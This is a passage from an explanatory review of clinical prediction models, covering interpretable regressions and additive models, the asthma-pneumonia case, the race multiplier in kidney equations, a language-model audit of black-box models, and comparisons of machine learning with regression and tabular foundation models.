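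In *Epidemiology beyond its limits*, McCullough, Maliniak and colleagues (2022) re-examined the 53 associations in Taubes's article that were specific enough to check. For each one, they looked for a recent summary of the studies and a verdict from an authoritative body, such as the International Agency for Research on Cancer. Taubes had presented 11 of the associations as real and one as false, and he was right about all 12. He had doubted the other 41.

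| Current status of the 41 doubted associations | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 11 | Alcohol and breast cancer, household radon and lung cancer, sun lamps and melanoma |
| Not causal | 5 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, abortion and breast cancer |
| Undecided | 25 | Hair dyes and leukaemia, red meat and breast cancer |

Ten of the 11 associations now in the causal group had a risk ratio below 3, so Taubes's threshold would have excluded them, even though public health bodies now accept them.

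Three of the 11 are arguable. The cancer agency classes red meat only as "probably" carcinogenic, and the statement on breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia describes an association. The statement on breast cancer and birth weight attributes the link to "factors that lead to a greater birthweight, or its consequences", so birth weight itself may be only a marker. Without these three, the share would be about a fifth instead of a quarter. Experts still disagree about most of the 41 after more than 25 years of further studies.

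So the record is better than Taubes expected, but not very good. It also doesn't quite vindicate black box research, because nine of the 11 verdicts came from the cancer agency, which considers animal experiments and biological mechanisms as well as epidemiology.

### Writing the biology down as equations

Some researchers start from the mechanism instead. They turn what biologists know about the parts of a cell into equations, then calculate how the cell will behave. *Computational modelling of aggressive B-cell lymphoma* (Jayawant, Vareli and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with regression and machine learning in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer of the immune cells that make antibodies. Standard treatment cures about 60% of patients.

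Doctors have long used a regression-based index, with predictors such as age and the blood level of a particular enzyme, to estimate which of these patients will do badly. The index does not explain why their cancer cells survive. Jayawant and colleagues group regression and the lasso with machine learning, and say the results of all three are frequently a "black box". Like Susser, they mean that the model gives little insight into the disease, even if it is easy to read.

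Many equation-based models of lymphoma describe NF-κB, a group of proteins that switch on genes for cell growth and survival. NF-κB also switches on the genes for its own inhibitors, so the more active it is, the more inhibitor the cell makes. A much simplified model of this needs two equations:

change in N per hour = a − b × I × N

change in I per hour = c × N − d × I

N is the amount of active NF-κB and I is the amount of inhibitor. The cell activates NF-κB at rate a, and the inhibitor shuts it down at a rate that depends on b. The cell makes inhibitor at a rate that depends on c and breaks it down at a rate that depends on d. When neither N nor I is changing, N equals √(ad / bc).

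Unlike a regression coefficient, each of these letters stands for a physical process that biologists can in principle measure or alter. If a mutation halves c, the cell makes inhibitor half as fast, and the balance point of N rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. We can calculate this without data from patients who have the mutation, but a regression would need such data to estimate the mutation's odds ratio. The real models have many more equations because NF-κB comes in up to 15 forms, and some of these models are linked to models of cell division and cell death.

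One research team used a linked model of this kind to study patients whose tumours have faults in two genes: BCL2, which helps cells avoid dying, and MYC, which makes them divide. In the simulation, changing BCL2 alone had little effect on cell death, and changing MYC alone had little effect on division. Changing both had a large effect, which matched results from clinical trials. A regression could describe the same pattern with an interaction term, but only with data from enough treated patients who had both faults.

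The team then built a simulation for each patient, raising or lowering the affected rates by 50% depending on the tumour's mutations. The simulations separated patients into groups with very different survival, and did so again in two further sets of patients. Adding the older clinical index improved the predictions, which suggests that age and blood tests contain information missing from the simulations.

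Writing a mechanism as equations does not guarantee that it is right. Models in which B cells divided and died at random reproduced the growth of whole cell populations, and for many years most researchers believed the process was random. When others followed single cells and their descendants, they found that a cell's fate was largely predictable from the state of its ancestor. The random models had fitted the data with the wrong mechanism, a problem Breiman also raised about regression.

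A correct mechanism does not always lead to a treatment. NF-κB drives many of these cancers, but drugs that block it broadly had severe side effects because the rest of the body needs it too.

Machine learning and simulation can also be combined. In one study, researchers ran many simulations of dividing B cells and used lasso regression to find which rates mattered most. The regression correctly identified the best targets for controlling cell division in the laboratory. Jayawant and colleagues think that doctors could similarly use machine learning to find high-risk patients and simulations to choose their drugs. They acknowledge that no trial has yet shown that assigning lymphoma treatments this way works better than giving everyone the same therapy. They argue that such a trial would be hard to fund because drug companies prefer to test new drugs in large groups and have little reason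 to divide patients into small ones.

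## Finding and correcting errors in an interpretable model

Biologists can write equations like the lymphoma ones for only a few diseases. Most clinical models still come from patient records, and they reproduce the patterns in those records, including some that would mislead a doctor choosing a treatment. One practical argument for interpretable models is that people can find and remove these patterns. The usual example is a study of pneumonia.

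### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and often safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset the neural network was ahead by only about 0.02.

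Another program in the project produced simple if-then rules, which were less accurate than the neural network but readable. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which brought their risk below that of other patients. If they had stayed at home, their risk would have been much higher than average.

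The team assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without asthmatics. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also get prompt treatment and therefore look low-risk. The team decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The regression also gave asthma a negative coefficient, but they could change it to zero or to a positive number.

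### A curve for each predictor

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalized additive model replaces each coefficient of a logistic regression with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function f turns the value of one predictor into a score on the log-odds scale, and the software estimates its shape from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every function is a straight line, f(x) = βx. Body temperature needs a curve because both low and high temperatures are dangerous. To calculate a patient's risk, a doctor looks up the patient's value on each graph, adds the scores to β₀, and converts the total to a probability. The software shifts each curve to average zero over all patients, so a positive score means a higher risk than average.

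Caruana and colleagues also added a few interaction terms for pairs of predictors, written f₁₂(x₁, x₂) and drawn as coloured maps instead of curves. The 46 predictors make 1,035 possible pairs, so the software fits the single curves first, ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and adds only the best ones. They kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 graphs, based on cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on parts of the training data that it was not fitted to. In the term for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest cancer patients and falls with age, while in patients without cancer it rises with age.

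The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The researchers fitted each model to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The additive models were slightly more accurate than the two black-box methods, which combine many decision trees. Most of the additive models' lead over logistic regression seems to have come from the shapes of their curves. For the regression, doctors had divided each continuous predictor into ranges by hand (ten for age). When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

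The researchers then used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 predictors and more than 4,000 terms. That is too many graphs to read, so they sorted each patient's terms by how much each added to the risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays. Sorting the terms explains a single prediction well, but a mistake like the asthma rule could go unnoticed if its term rarely ranks near the top for any patient.

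### What the pneumonia curves looked like

The 2015 model associated asthma with a lower risk of death, as the 1990s models had. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not recognised the problem with chronic lung disease or chest pain, although they had a logistic regression they could read.

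Other graphs had odd shapes too.

| Predictor | What the graph looked like | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 91% of patients had a rate of 0, and nobody had one between 40 and 120 | Normal or unmeasured rates went into the records as 0 |
| Blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test | Lower risk for patients with a value of 0 | Doctors did not order the test for patients who looked well |
| Age | Risk jumped at 67 and at 86, and dropped after 100 | Possibly retirement at the first jump and different treatment at the second; very few patients were over 100 |

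The heart-rate graph shows why it is useful to look at a whole curve. A logistic regression with one coefficient for heart rate would have counted most of the patients as having a heart rate of zero, and the coefficient might still have looked ordinary. The proposed reasons for the jumps in the age curve are guesses. Caruana and colleagues list overfitting, correlation with other predictors and unmeasured factors as other possible explanations, and say that retraining with a different set of predictors would change some of the curves.

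Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the pneumonia data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. The odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. Patients with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, also had a lower risk than expected. The researchers searched intensive-care records from a Boston hospital for treatments that might explain such patterns. In the most recent records, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that range. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. This is much better evidence for an effect of treatment than a plausible story alone, though the researchers say that only prospective studies could establish the causal link.

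### Editing a curve

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), in *GAM Changer*, built a tool that lets doctors change an additive model by dragging its curves on a screen. In their worked example, which is hypothetical but uses the pneumonia data, a doctor selects the bar for asthma and deletes it, which changes its score from −0.2 to 0. For an 86-year-old whose other predictors are average, the sum before the edit is:

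−2.2 (baseline) + 0.35 (age) − 0.2 (asthma) = −2.05, or a risk of 11.4%

Afterwards it is −1.85, or 13.6%.

The doctor also flattens the drop in risk after age 100. This edit affects 28 of the 5,000 test patients, and the model misclassifies two more of them, so accuracy falls by 0.0004. The doctor draws a straight line from 81 to 87 to remove a sudden rise between ages 86 and 87. The tool records each change and the reason for it, and the doctor can undo any change. Wang and colleagues admit that the tool can't stop someone from adding a harmful bias. According to *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a follow-up paper, companies already edit models routinely to comply with regulations.

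A score of 0 gives asthmatics the average risk, but Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatics' risk without hospital care is much higher. The data can't supply the right score because nearly all the asthmatics got intensive care, which is the positivity problem again. The doctor therefore has to choose a score from medical knowledge or leave it at 0 as a compromise.

Test data can't show whether the edit was an improvement either. The test patients came from the same hospitals and got the same care as the training patients, so a model that rates asthmatics as safe will score better on them than the corrected one. In the slides for his talk *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana points out that the original model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under current care, and is wrong only for deciding how to treat them.

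Deleting a predictor may also leave its signal in others. For example, in an invented group of 10,000 pneumonia patients where wheezing is related to death only through asthma, wheezing may still carry asthma's signal after asthma is deleted from the model.

| | Wheezing | Not wheezing |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 30 of 600 die | 20 of 400 die |
| No asthma | 90 of 900 die | 810 of 8,100 die |
| All patients | 120 of 1,500 die (8.0%) | 830 of 8,500 die (9.8%) |

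With asthma and wheezing both in the model, wheezing has an odds ratio of 1. If researchers remove the asthma variable and refit the model, the odds ratio for wheezing falls to 0.80. The model still predicts a lower than average risk for wheezing asthmatics, but it now does the same for 900 wheezing patients without asthma, who never received the extra care that asthmatics did.

For this reason Caruana advises researchers to keep a suspect predictor in the model while fitting it and to edit its curve afterwards. This works well if the curve contains the whole pattern. However, the fitting method for these additive models adjusts the predictors in turn, in small steps, so overlapping predictors tend to share a pattern. In the pneumonia model, a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease would keep the reduction in risk for lung disease after a doctor had deleted the one for asthma.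 The tool by Wang and colleagues helps users find overlapping predictors by listing those that differ most between the selected patients and everyone else.

### The race coefficient in kidney tests

Some questionable coefficients stay in use for decades because readers find them plausible. One was the multiplier for Black patients in the equations doctors use to estimate kidney function.

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware describe in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (2023) how race entered the calculation. In 1999 researchers fitted a regression to data from 1,628 kidney patients, using an automatic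 procedure to choose the predictors. Study staff had classified patients as Black by skin colour. At the same measured filtration rate, Black patients had higher creatinine on average, so the equation multiplied their estimates by a fixed number, 1.21 in the widely used version and 1.159 in a 2009 successor.

Suppose a patient's creatinine, age and sex give an estimate of 55. Doctors classify an estimate below 60 as at least moderate chronic kidney disease. With the 2009 multiplier, a Black patient with the same results has an estimate of 64 and falls outside that category.

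The 1999 researchers justified the multiplier by citing earlier studies that "black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies used convenience samples and had no validated way of measuring muscle. They also point out that the equations with the multiplier performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. If greater muscle mass were common to all Black people, the multiplier should have worked for these groups too.

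*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the old equation, citing a national survey in which Black Americans had on average 11% more muscle mass than white Americans, not far from the size of the multiplier. A British study, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, describes an American cohort in which the correction for ethnicity shrank from 20% to 3.3% once researchers added measures of body composition. That partly supports the muscle explanation, but also suggests that the equation should have used body composition instead of race. Genes may also matter. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to variants of a gene involved in making creatine, which muscles turn into creatinine.

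So the association was real in American data, but its cause remains uncertain, and the coefficient alone could not settle it.

In 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended an equation without race the following year. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force advised all American laboratories to adopt the new equation immediately. Researchers had refitted the whole equation without race, so that the other coefficients could adjust, instead of only deleting the race multiplier. Deletion alone lowers estimates for Black patients by about 14%, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*.

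If creatinine really does differ between the groups, a single equation can't be the best fit for all of them. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites two studies that disagree about how much accuracy is lost. In one, the new equation assigned patients to disease stages about as well as the old one and had a modest bias. In the other, removing race led to larger errors, even after accounting for other influences on creatinine. Both studies recommended cystatin C, a different blood marker that gives accurate estimates without race.

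A GFR estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis, and one that is too low can deny a patient a drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early cancer drug trials. Without the race term, the number who would have been ineligible or needed a different dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

Anyone could read the multiplier in the published equation, so it was easy to criticise once people began to doubt it. But it stayed in use for more than two decades, probably because the muscle explanation sounded reasonable to most doctors who read it.

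### Do people notice the errors?

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight predictors. Everyone received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

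People who saw the two-predictor model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-predictor black box followed those of their model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the coefficients corrected this estimate less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

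In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse than those who did not, but with it the two groups did about equally well.

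It is unclear how far this applies to medicine. The participants were not experts, and the researchers tested only one model in one field. They also tested whether people spot a bad prediction for an unusual case, which is different from spotting a bad coefficient. The researchers designed the unusual case by reading the coefficients, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The results suggest that doctors should form their own view of a patient before looking at a model, and that hospital software should flag unusual patients.

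In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) fitted an additive model to 15,589 intensive-care stays in Münster, Germany, to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer went through all 85 of its graphs in four hours, about three minutes per graph. They found problems in 33 graphs and removed 18 from the model.

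The team's most useful discovery concerned a blood-clotting test. Histograms of the patients' values showed that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting, so five curves based on earlier patients no longer applied. The team had not known about this problem, which would have been very hard to find from predictions alone.

The most common reason for removing a graph was that nobody could interpret it. All five pair terms were removed for this reason, although Caruana and colleagues had considered pairs readable. The team noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something real. They expected another team would have made different choices. The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the inspection, but it had been 0.681 before the researchers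 added the pair terms, so removing them probably explains the improvement. Nobody knew in advance which curves were wrong, so the study can't show how many errors the doctors missed.

### Auditing a black box through its predictions

A neural network can't be read directly, as the Münster team read their curves, but anyone who can run it can enter invented patients, change one characteristic at a time, and see how the predicted risk changes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to do this. They planted the errors themselves so that they knew the right answers.

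They used the records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. From 25 predictors they trained eight models of death or disability after a stroke, including logistic regressions, additive models, boosted trees and neural networks. They then made 24 flawed copies with one error each. The errors were of three kinds:

- For a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients, the copy underestimated the risk by 1 on the log-odds scale.
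- The effect of an established risk factor, such as age or drowsiness, was the wrong way round.
- The risk jumped or dropped by 1 at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, seeing only their predictions and not knowing which were flawed. It found the planted error in 69 of 72 runs (96%, confidence interval 80% to 99%) and listed it first in 68 of those 69. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression with a reversed effect for a disorder of spatial vision. This was the smallest of the reversed effects, and someone who could read the coefficients might have seen it immediately.

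False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the models. Of these, 60% failed a test that the researchers had set beforehand. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too minor to pass, typically small steps in the boosted trees and additive models. But 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The audits listed more problems per run for the clean models (17.3) than for the flawed ones (10.0). A hospital would have to check each report with a program before a doctor reviewed it.

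A short script by Liu and Yang found all 24 errors. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of error to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, but did not mention that anyone had planted errors. It is unknown how well GPT-6 Astra would find an unexpected kind of error. The planted errors were also large, whereas the asthma score of −0.2 in the pneumonia model was smaller than the one reversed effect that the audits missed.

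Still, the result weakens the pneumonia team's argument for rejecting their neural network. They feared patterns they could not list, and an audit like this can now list many of them. A hospital could also correct a black box by adding a function to its output, which is how Liu and Yang planted their errors. To remove the effect of asthma, it could enter every patient as non-asthmatic. As with an edited curve, some of the pattern might remain in the other predictors.

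GPT-6 Astra also wrote an equation to imitate each model. These equations accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds on average, compared with 95.9% for a simpler equation fitted by an analyst. However, they had a median of 128 terms, which made them barely readable.

Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra for any relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect. It listed 601 from the eight clean models, and the researchers tested them on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of predictors. An ordinary regression scan of the original data produced a shorter list, and 28% of it held up. When the researchers first discarded candidates that failed a check on the training data, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's remaining relationships and 30% of the scan's held up. With duplicates removed, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's relationships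 had held up, and the scan had also found 16 of them.

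## How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Being able to read and correct a model is less useful if a black box would predict much better. In the pneumonia data, the model with readable curves was no less accurate than a black box, but that was one disease and one set of records. Other comparisons suggest that the loss of accuracy depends mainly on the type of input. It is usually small for a short table of measurements but can be large for a scan.

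### The 2019 review

Defenders of regression most often cite a comparison that is now old, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019). It found 71 papers from January 2016 to August 2017 that had built both a logistic regression and a machine-learning model to predict the same yes-or-no outcome. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and 8 outcome events per predictor. The machine-learning methods were mostly decision trees, random forests, support vector machines (which look for the boundary that best separates two groups) and neural networks. Nearly all the neural networks had a single hidden layer.

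Many of these studies did not compare the two models fairly. For each pairing, the reviewers checked whether the testing was sound and whether the researchers had used the same approach for both models when selecting variables, handling continuous measurements, choosing candidate predictors and correcting for rare outcomes. They rated a pairing as at high risk of bias if it failed or was unclear on any of these points.

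The reviewers compared AUCs on the log-odds scale because an AUC can't go above 1. The last column of the table shows what their results mean for a regression with an AUC of 0.75.

| Pairings | Number | Advantage of machine learning in log-odds of AUC | Machine-learning AUC if regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

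So machine learning looked better only in the doubtful comparisons. The interval for the fairer comparisons still allows for an average gain or loss of up to about 0.03, and one method could be clearly better for some diseases even if the average difference is zero. On the other hand, most of the regressions were basic. Only seven of the 71 studies reported checking whether a predictor's relationship with the outcome was curved.

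The review could compare the models on little besides AUC. Of the 71 studies, 56 did not address calibration, and only one used decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of treating the right patients against the harm of treating the wrong ones. Christodoulou and colleagues also excluded models that made predictions from images or signals. They found 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors, all at high risk of bias, and in these machine learning performed slightly worse, if anything.

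### Why short tables favour regression

Clinical tables are noisy. Two patients with the same age, blood pressure and creatinine often have different outcomes, because much of what decides the outcome is not in the table. A flexible model can fit some of this noise as if it were a pattern. Doctors have also usually chosen the predictors because risk rises or falls steadily with them, so a weighted sum already captures most of the signal. In Shmueli's terms, the flexible model reduces a bias that was already small and increases variance.

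More patients would reduce the variance, but complex models need many more than a regression does. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* cites a study in which a random forest needed over 20 times as many events per predictor as a regression to perform stably. If ten events per predictor are enough for a regression, it would need about 1,060 patients with 19 predictors and an outcome in 18% of patients, the median values in the 2019 review. A random forest would need more than 21,000.

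A stomach cancer study is an example of what happens with too few. In *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) used ten algorithms to predict which patients would have no more than 10% of their tumour still alive after chemotherapy and an immune drug. Each algorithm used the same five blood measures of stress hormone, nutrition and inflammation. They trained the models on 335 patients at one hospital and tested them on 114 later patients there and 289 patients at three other hospitals. XGBoost, in the table below, is a widely used program for boosted trees.

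| AUC | Training patients | Later patients, same hospital | Patients at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.873 | 0.816 | 0.830 |
| Random forest | 0.984 | 0.856 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 0.991 | 0.845 | 0.792 |

In Li and colleagues' study, the random forest performed best at their own hospital, but the regression performed best at the other hospitals. The tree models had fitted the training patients almost perfectly, and some of the patterns they fitted did not hold elsewhere. The evidence for the regression is not strong, though, because its confidence interval at the other hospitals, 0.78 to 0.87, includes the results of the other two models. Li and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and they chose the regression partly because of its results at those hospitals, so the patients there were not a fully independent test of it.

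Some studies are too small to show whether an interpretable model is less accurate. Juković, Stošić and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, followed 78 patients in Serbia after surgery for a slow bleed over the surface of the brain. Six models had AUCs between 0.870 and 0.885, with logistic regression at 0.881. They calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.031, about twice the gap between their best and worst models. They warn readers not to take the result as evidence that the models are equally good, which many similar papers fail to do.

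Most of the accuracy in that study came from one predictor, a doctor's rating of how well the patient could function before the operation. Without it, the regression's AUC fell to 0.779 and XGBoost's to 0.726.

Pooling small studies doesn't necessarily show which kind of model is more accurate. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of models that predict whether the surgical join will leak after stomach cancer surgery, and judged 17 to be at high risk of bias. On patients from outside the original data, the pooled AUC was 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.094). The machine-learning figure comes from only two studies, which appear to be a random forest (AUC 0.78) and a logistic regression fitted with the lasso (AUC 0.871). Christodoulou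 and colleagues would have counted the second as regression, so the apparent advantage of machine learning may come mostly from a regression model.

### Large samples of the wrong data

Complex models sometimes perform poorly even with data from many patients. Giacobbe and colleagues discuss a deep neural network designed to distinguish candidaemia, a bloodstream infection with the yeast *Candida*, from bacterial infection. It used routine laboratory results such as platelet counts, along with earlier *Candida* colonisation, from more than 12,000 bloodstream infections. Its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 58%. The other published figures imply that about one infection in ten was *Candida*, so among 1,000 infections the network would correctly flag about 70 of the 100 caused by *Candida* and wrongly flag about 380 of the 900 caused by bacteria.

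This is about as good as older regressions based on known risk factors and far fewer patients. Giacobbe and colleagues call this the "accuracy paradox" and explain it by differences in the data. Large datasets come from billing codes and routine tests, while small ones often contain details that someone looked up by hand, such as whether the patient had a catheter in a vein. A regression with the right five facts can match a network trained on thousands of patients without them.

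They also find the result impressive in one respect, because no doctor could predict candidaemia from platelet counts and similar tests. But adding the network's inputs to an established blood marker of fungal infection did not improve predictions. The paradox is not universal, and they cite a study in which machine learning predicted resistance to four common antibiotics in urinary infections better than logistic regression did. If software learns to extract the missing details from doctors' notes, the paradox may disappear.

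### Where complex models are ahead

Since the 2019 review, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which can make predictions from fewer patients' records. These are large neural networks trained in advance on millions of simulated tables, and the best known is TabPFN. A researcher gives the model the records of past patients and a new patient's values, and it returns a risk without being fitted to those records. Because its training has already covered the kinds of relationships common in tables, it has less to learn from each hospital's data.

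*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital, with 289 to 1,741 patients each. TabPFN and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, performed best overall. For blood clots in intensive care, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.777 and logistic regression 0.693. For strokes of unknown cause, their AUCs were 0.887 and 0.831 with laboratory tests as predictors, but 0.784 and 0.785 with heart ultrasound measurements. Other neural networks designed for tables performed poorly, and one ranked patients less accurately than chance. The models were tested only on patients from the same hospital, the setting in which Li and colleagues' tree models had also looked good.

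TabPFN also outperformed linear models in two studies of single diseases. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN*, it had an AUC of 0.822, against 0.728 for logistic regression on the same ten predictors, although the sample was small. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, it was the best model at ranking patients by their risk of acute kidney injury.

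TabPFN does not always beat older black boxes. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026), Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues tested it against 12 established models on 12 tasks, with 788 to 139,528 patients. It scored higher than the best established model on two tasks and lower on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. The best established model was always a boosted-tree model or a random forest, never a regression. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a newer version of TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) and lower on MIMIC, a large set of American intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819).

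All of these gains are in ranking. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tests whether the predicted risks are also right, using simulated patients whose true risks are known. Its 48 main scenarios vary the shape of the relationship between predictors and risk, the frequency of the outcome, and the number of patients, from 200 to 3,000. It compares three foundation models with a penalised logistic regression that stays stable when events are few.

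One of Ebrahim's measures was the calibration slope, which is 1 for a perfect model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. In 36 or 37 scenarios, each foundation model's slope was as close to 1 as the regression's, within a margin he had set beforehand. Each was clearly better than the regression in only four, all with 200 patients, about six of whom (3%) had the outcome. The remaining results were inconclusive. Even 3,000 patients were often too few for any method to be well calibrated. When 10% or 30% of patients had the outcome, only 63% to 83% of samples gave well-calibrated risks with the regression or the two better foundation models.

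Ebrahim's fixed scenarios had only eight predictors, which may have suited the regression. He also drew 1,000 designs at random, with up to 30 predictors. The foundation models had clearly smaller calibration errors than the regression in 25% to 38% of these designs and clearly larger errors in none. Most of the designs where they did better had small samples and many predictors. On real data, every model misjudged risk when the outcome was much more common in one population than in another. Recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected this.

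A foundation model is worth trying when there are few patients and many predictors, but the risks it predicts need the same checks as any other model's.

#### Whole health records

Someone has to choose a regression's predictors, and a patient's full history does not fit easily into a short list. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the design of an early GPT language model to medical histories. Their model, Delphi-2M, represents a medical history as a sequence of diagnoses with ages attached, much as a language model represents a text as a sequence of words, and predicts which diagnosis will come next and when. They trained it on 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research study, and tested it on 1.93 million Danes without changing any of its 2.2 million weights.

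Delphi-2M covers more than 1,000 diseases with an average AUC of about 0.76, which falls to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the usual clinical scores, and predicted death better. It predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test of average sugar levels. Its main strength is that one model covers so many diseases, including diseases for which nobody has built a score.

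Other models trained on health records have small and uneven leads. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), the RAVEN model ranked patients better than logistic regression and boosted trees for knee osteoarthritis, among women of all ages and men under 60. Its margin over regression was between 0.01 and 0.06. For chronic lung disease, regression did slightly better than RAVEN among women over 60. But in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), health-record models predicted cancer three years ahead better than XGBoost predicted it one year ahead.

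#### Images

*Fracture Risk Prediction in Adults Over 50 Years Old* (2026) used health records and measurements from DXA, the low-dose X-ray scan that measures bone density, to predict fractures. The best model was a Cox regression, an interpretable model similar to logistic regression but used for the time until an event. Its C-index, which is like an AUC but takes account of timing, was 0.779, compared with 0.771 for the best machine-learning method and 0.653 for the FRAX fracture-risk calculator.

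*Self-supervised DXA representations encode multi-system disease risk, biological aging and heritability* (2026) describes a neural network that used the whole scan image instead of the scanner's measurements. Of the people who developed hip arthrosis in the first year, the network had placed 75% in the highest quarter of predicted risk. A model that used the scanner's measurements had placed 43% there. Both models also used age, sex and body mass.

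The pixels evidently contain information that the scanner's measurements leave out, so no regression on those measurements can recover it. A regression on hundreds of thousands of pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. For images and signals, a readable model is often much less accurate than a neural network, at least until someone discovers what the network is measuring and turns it into a number.

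### Is the trade-off a myth?

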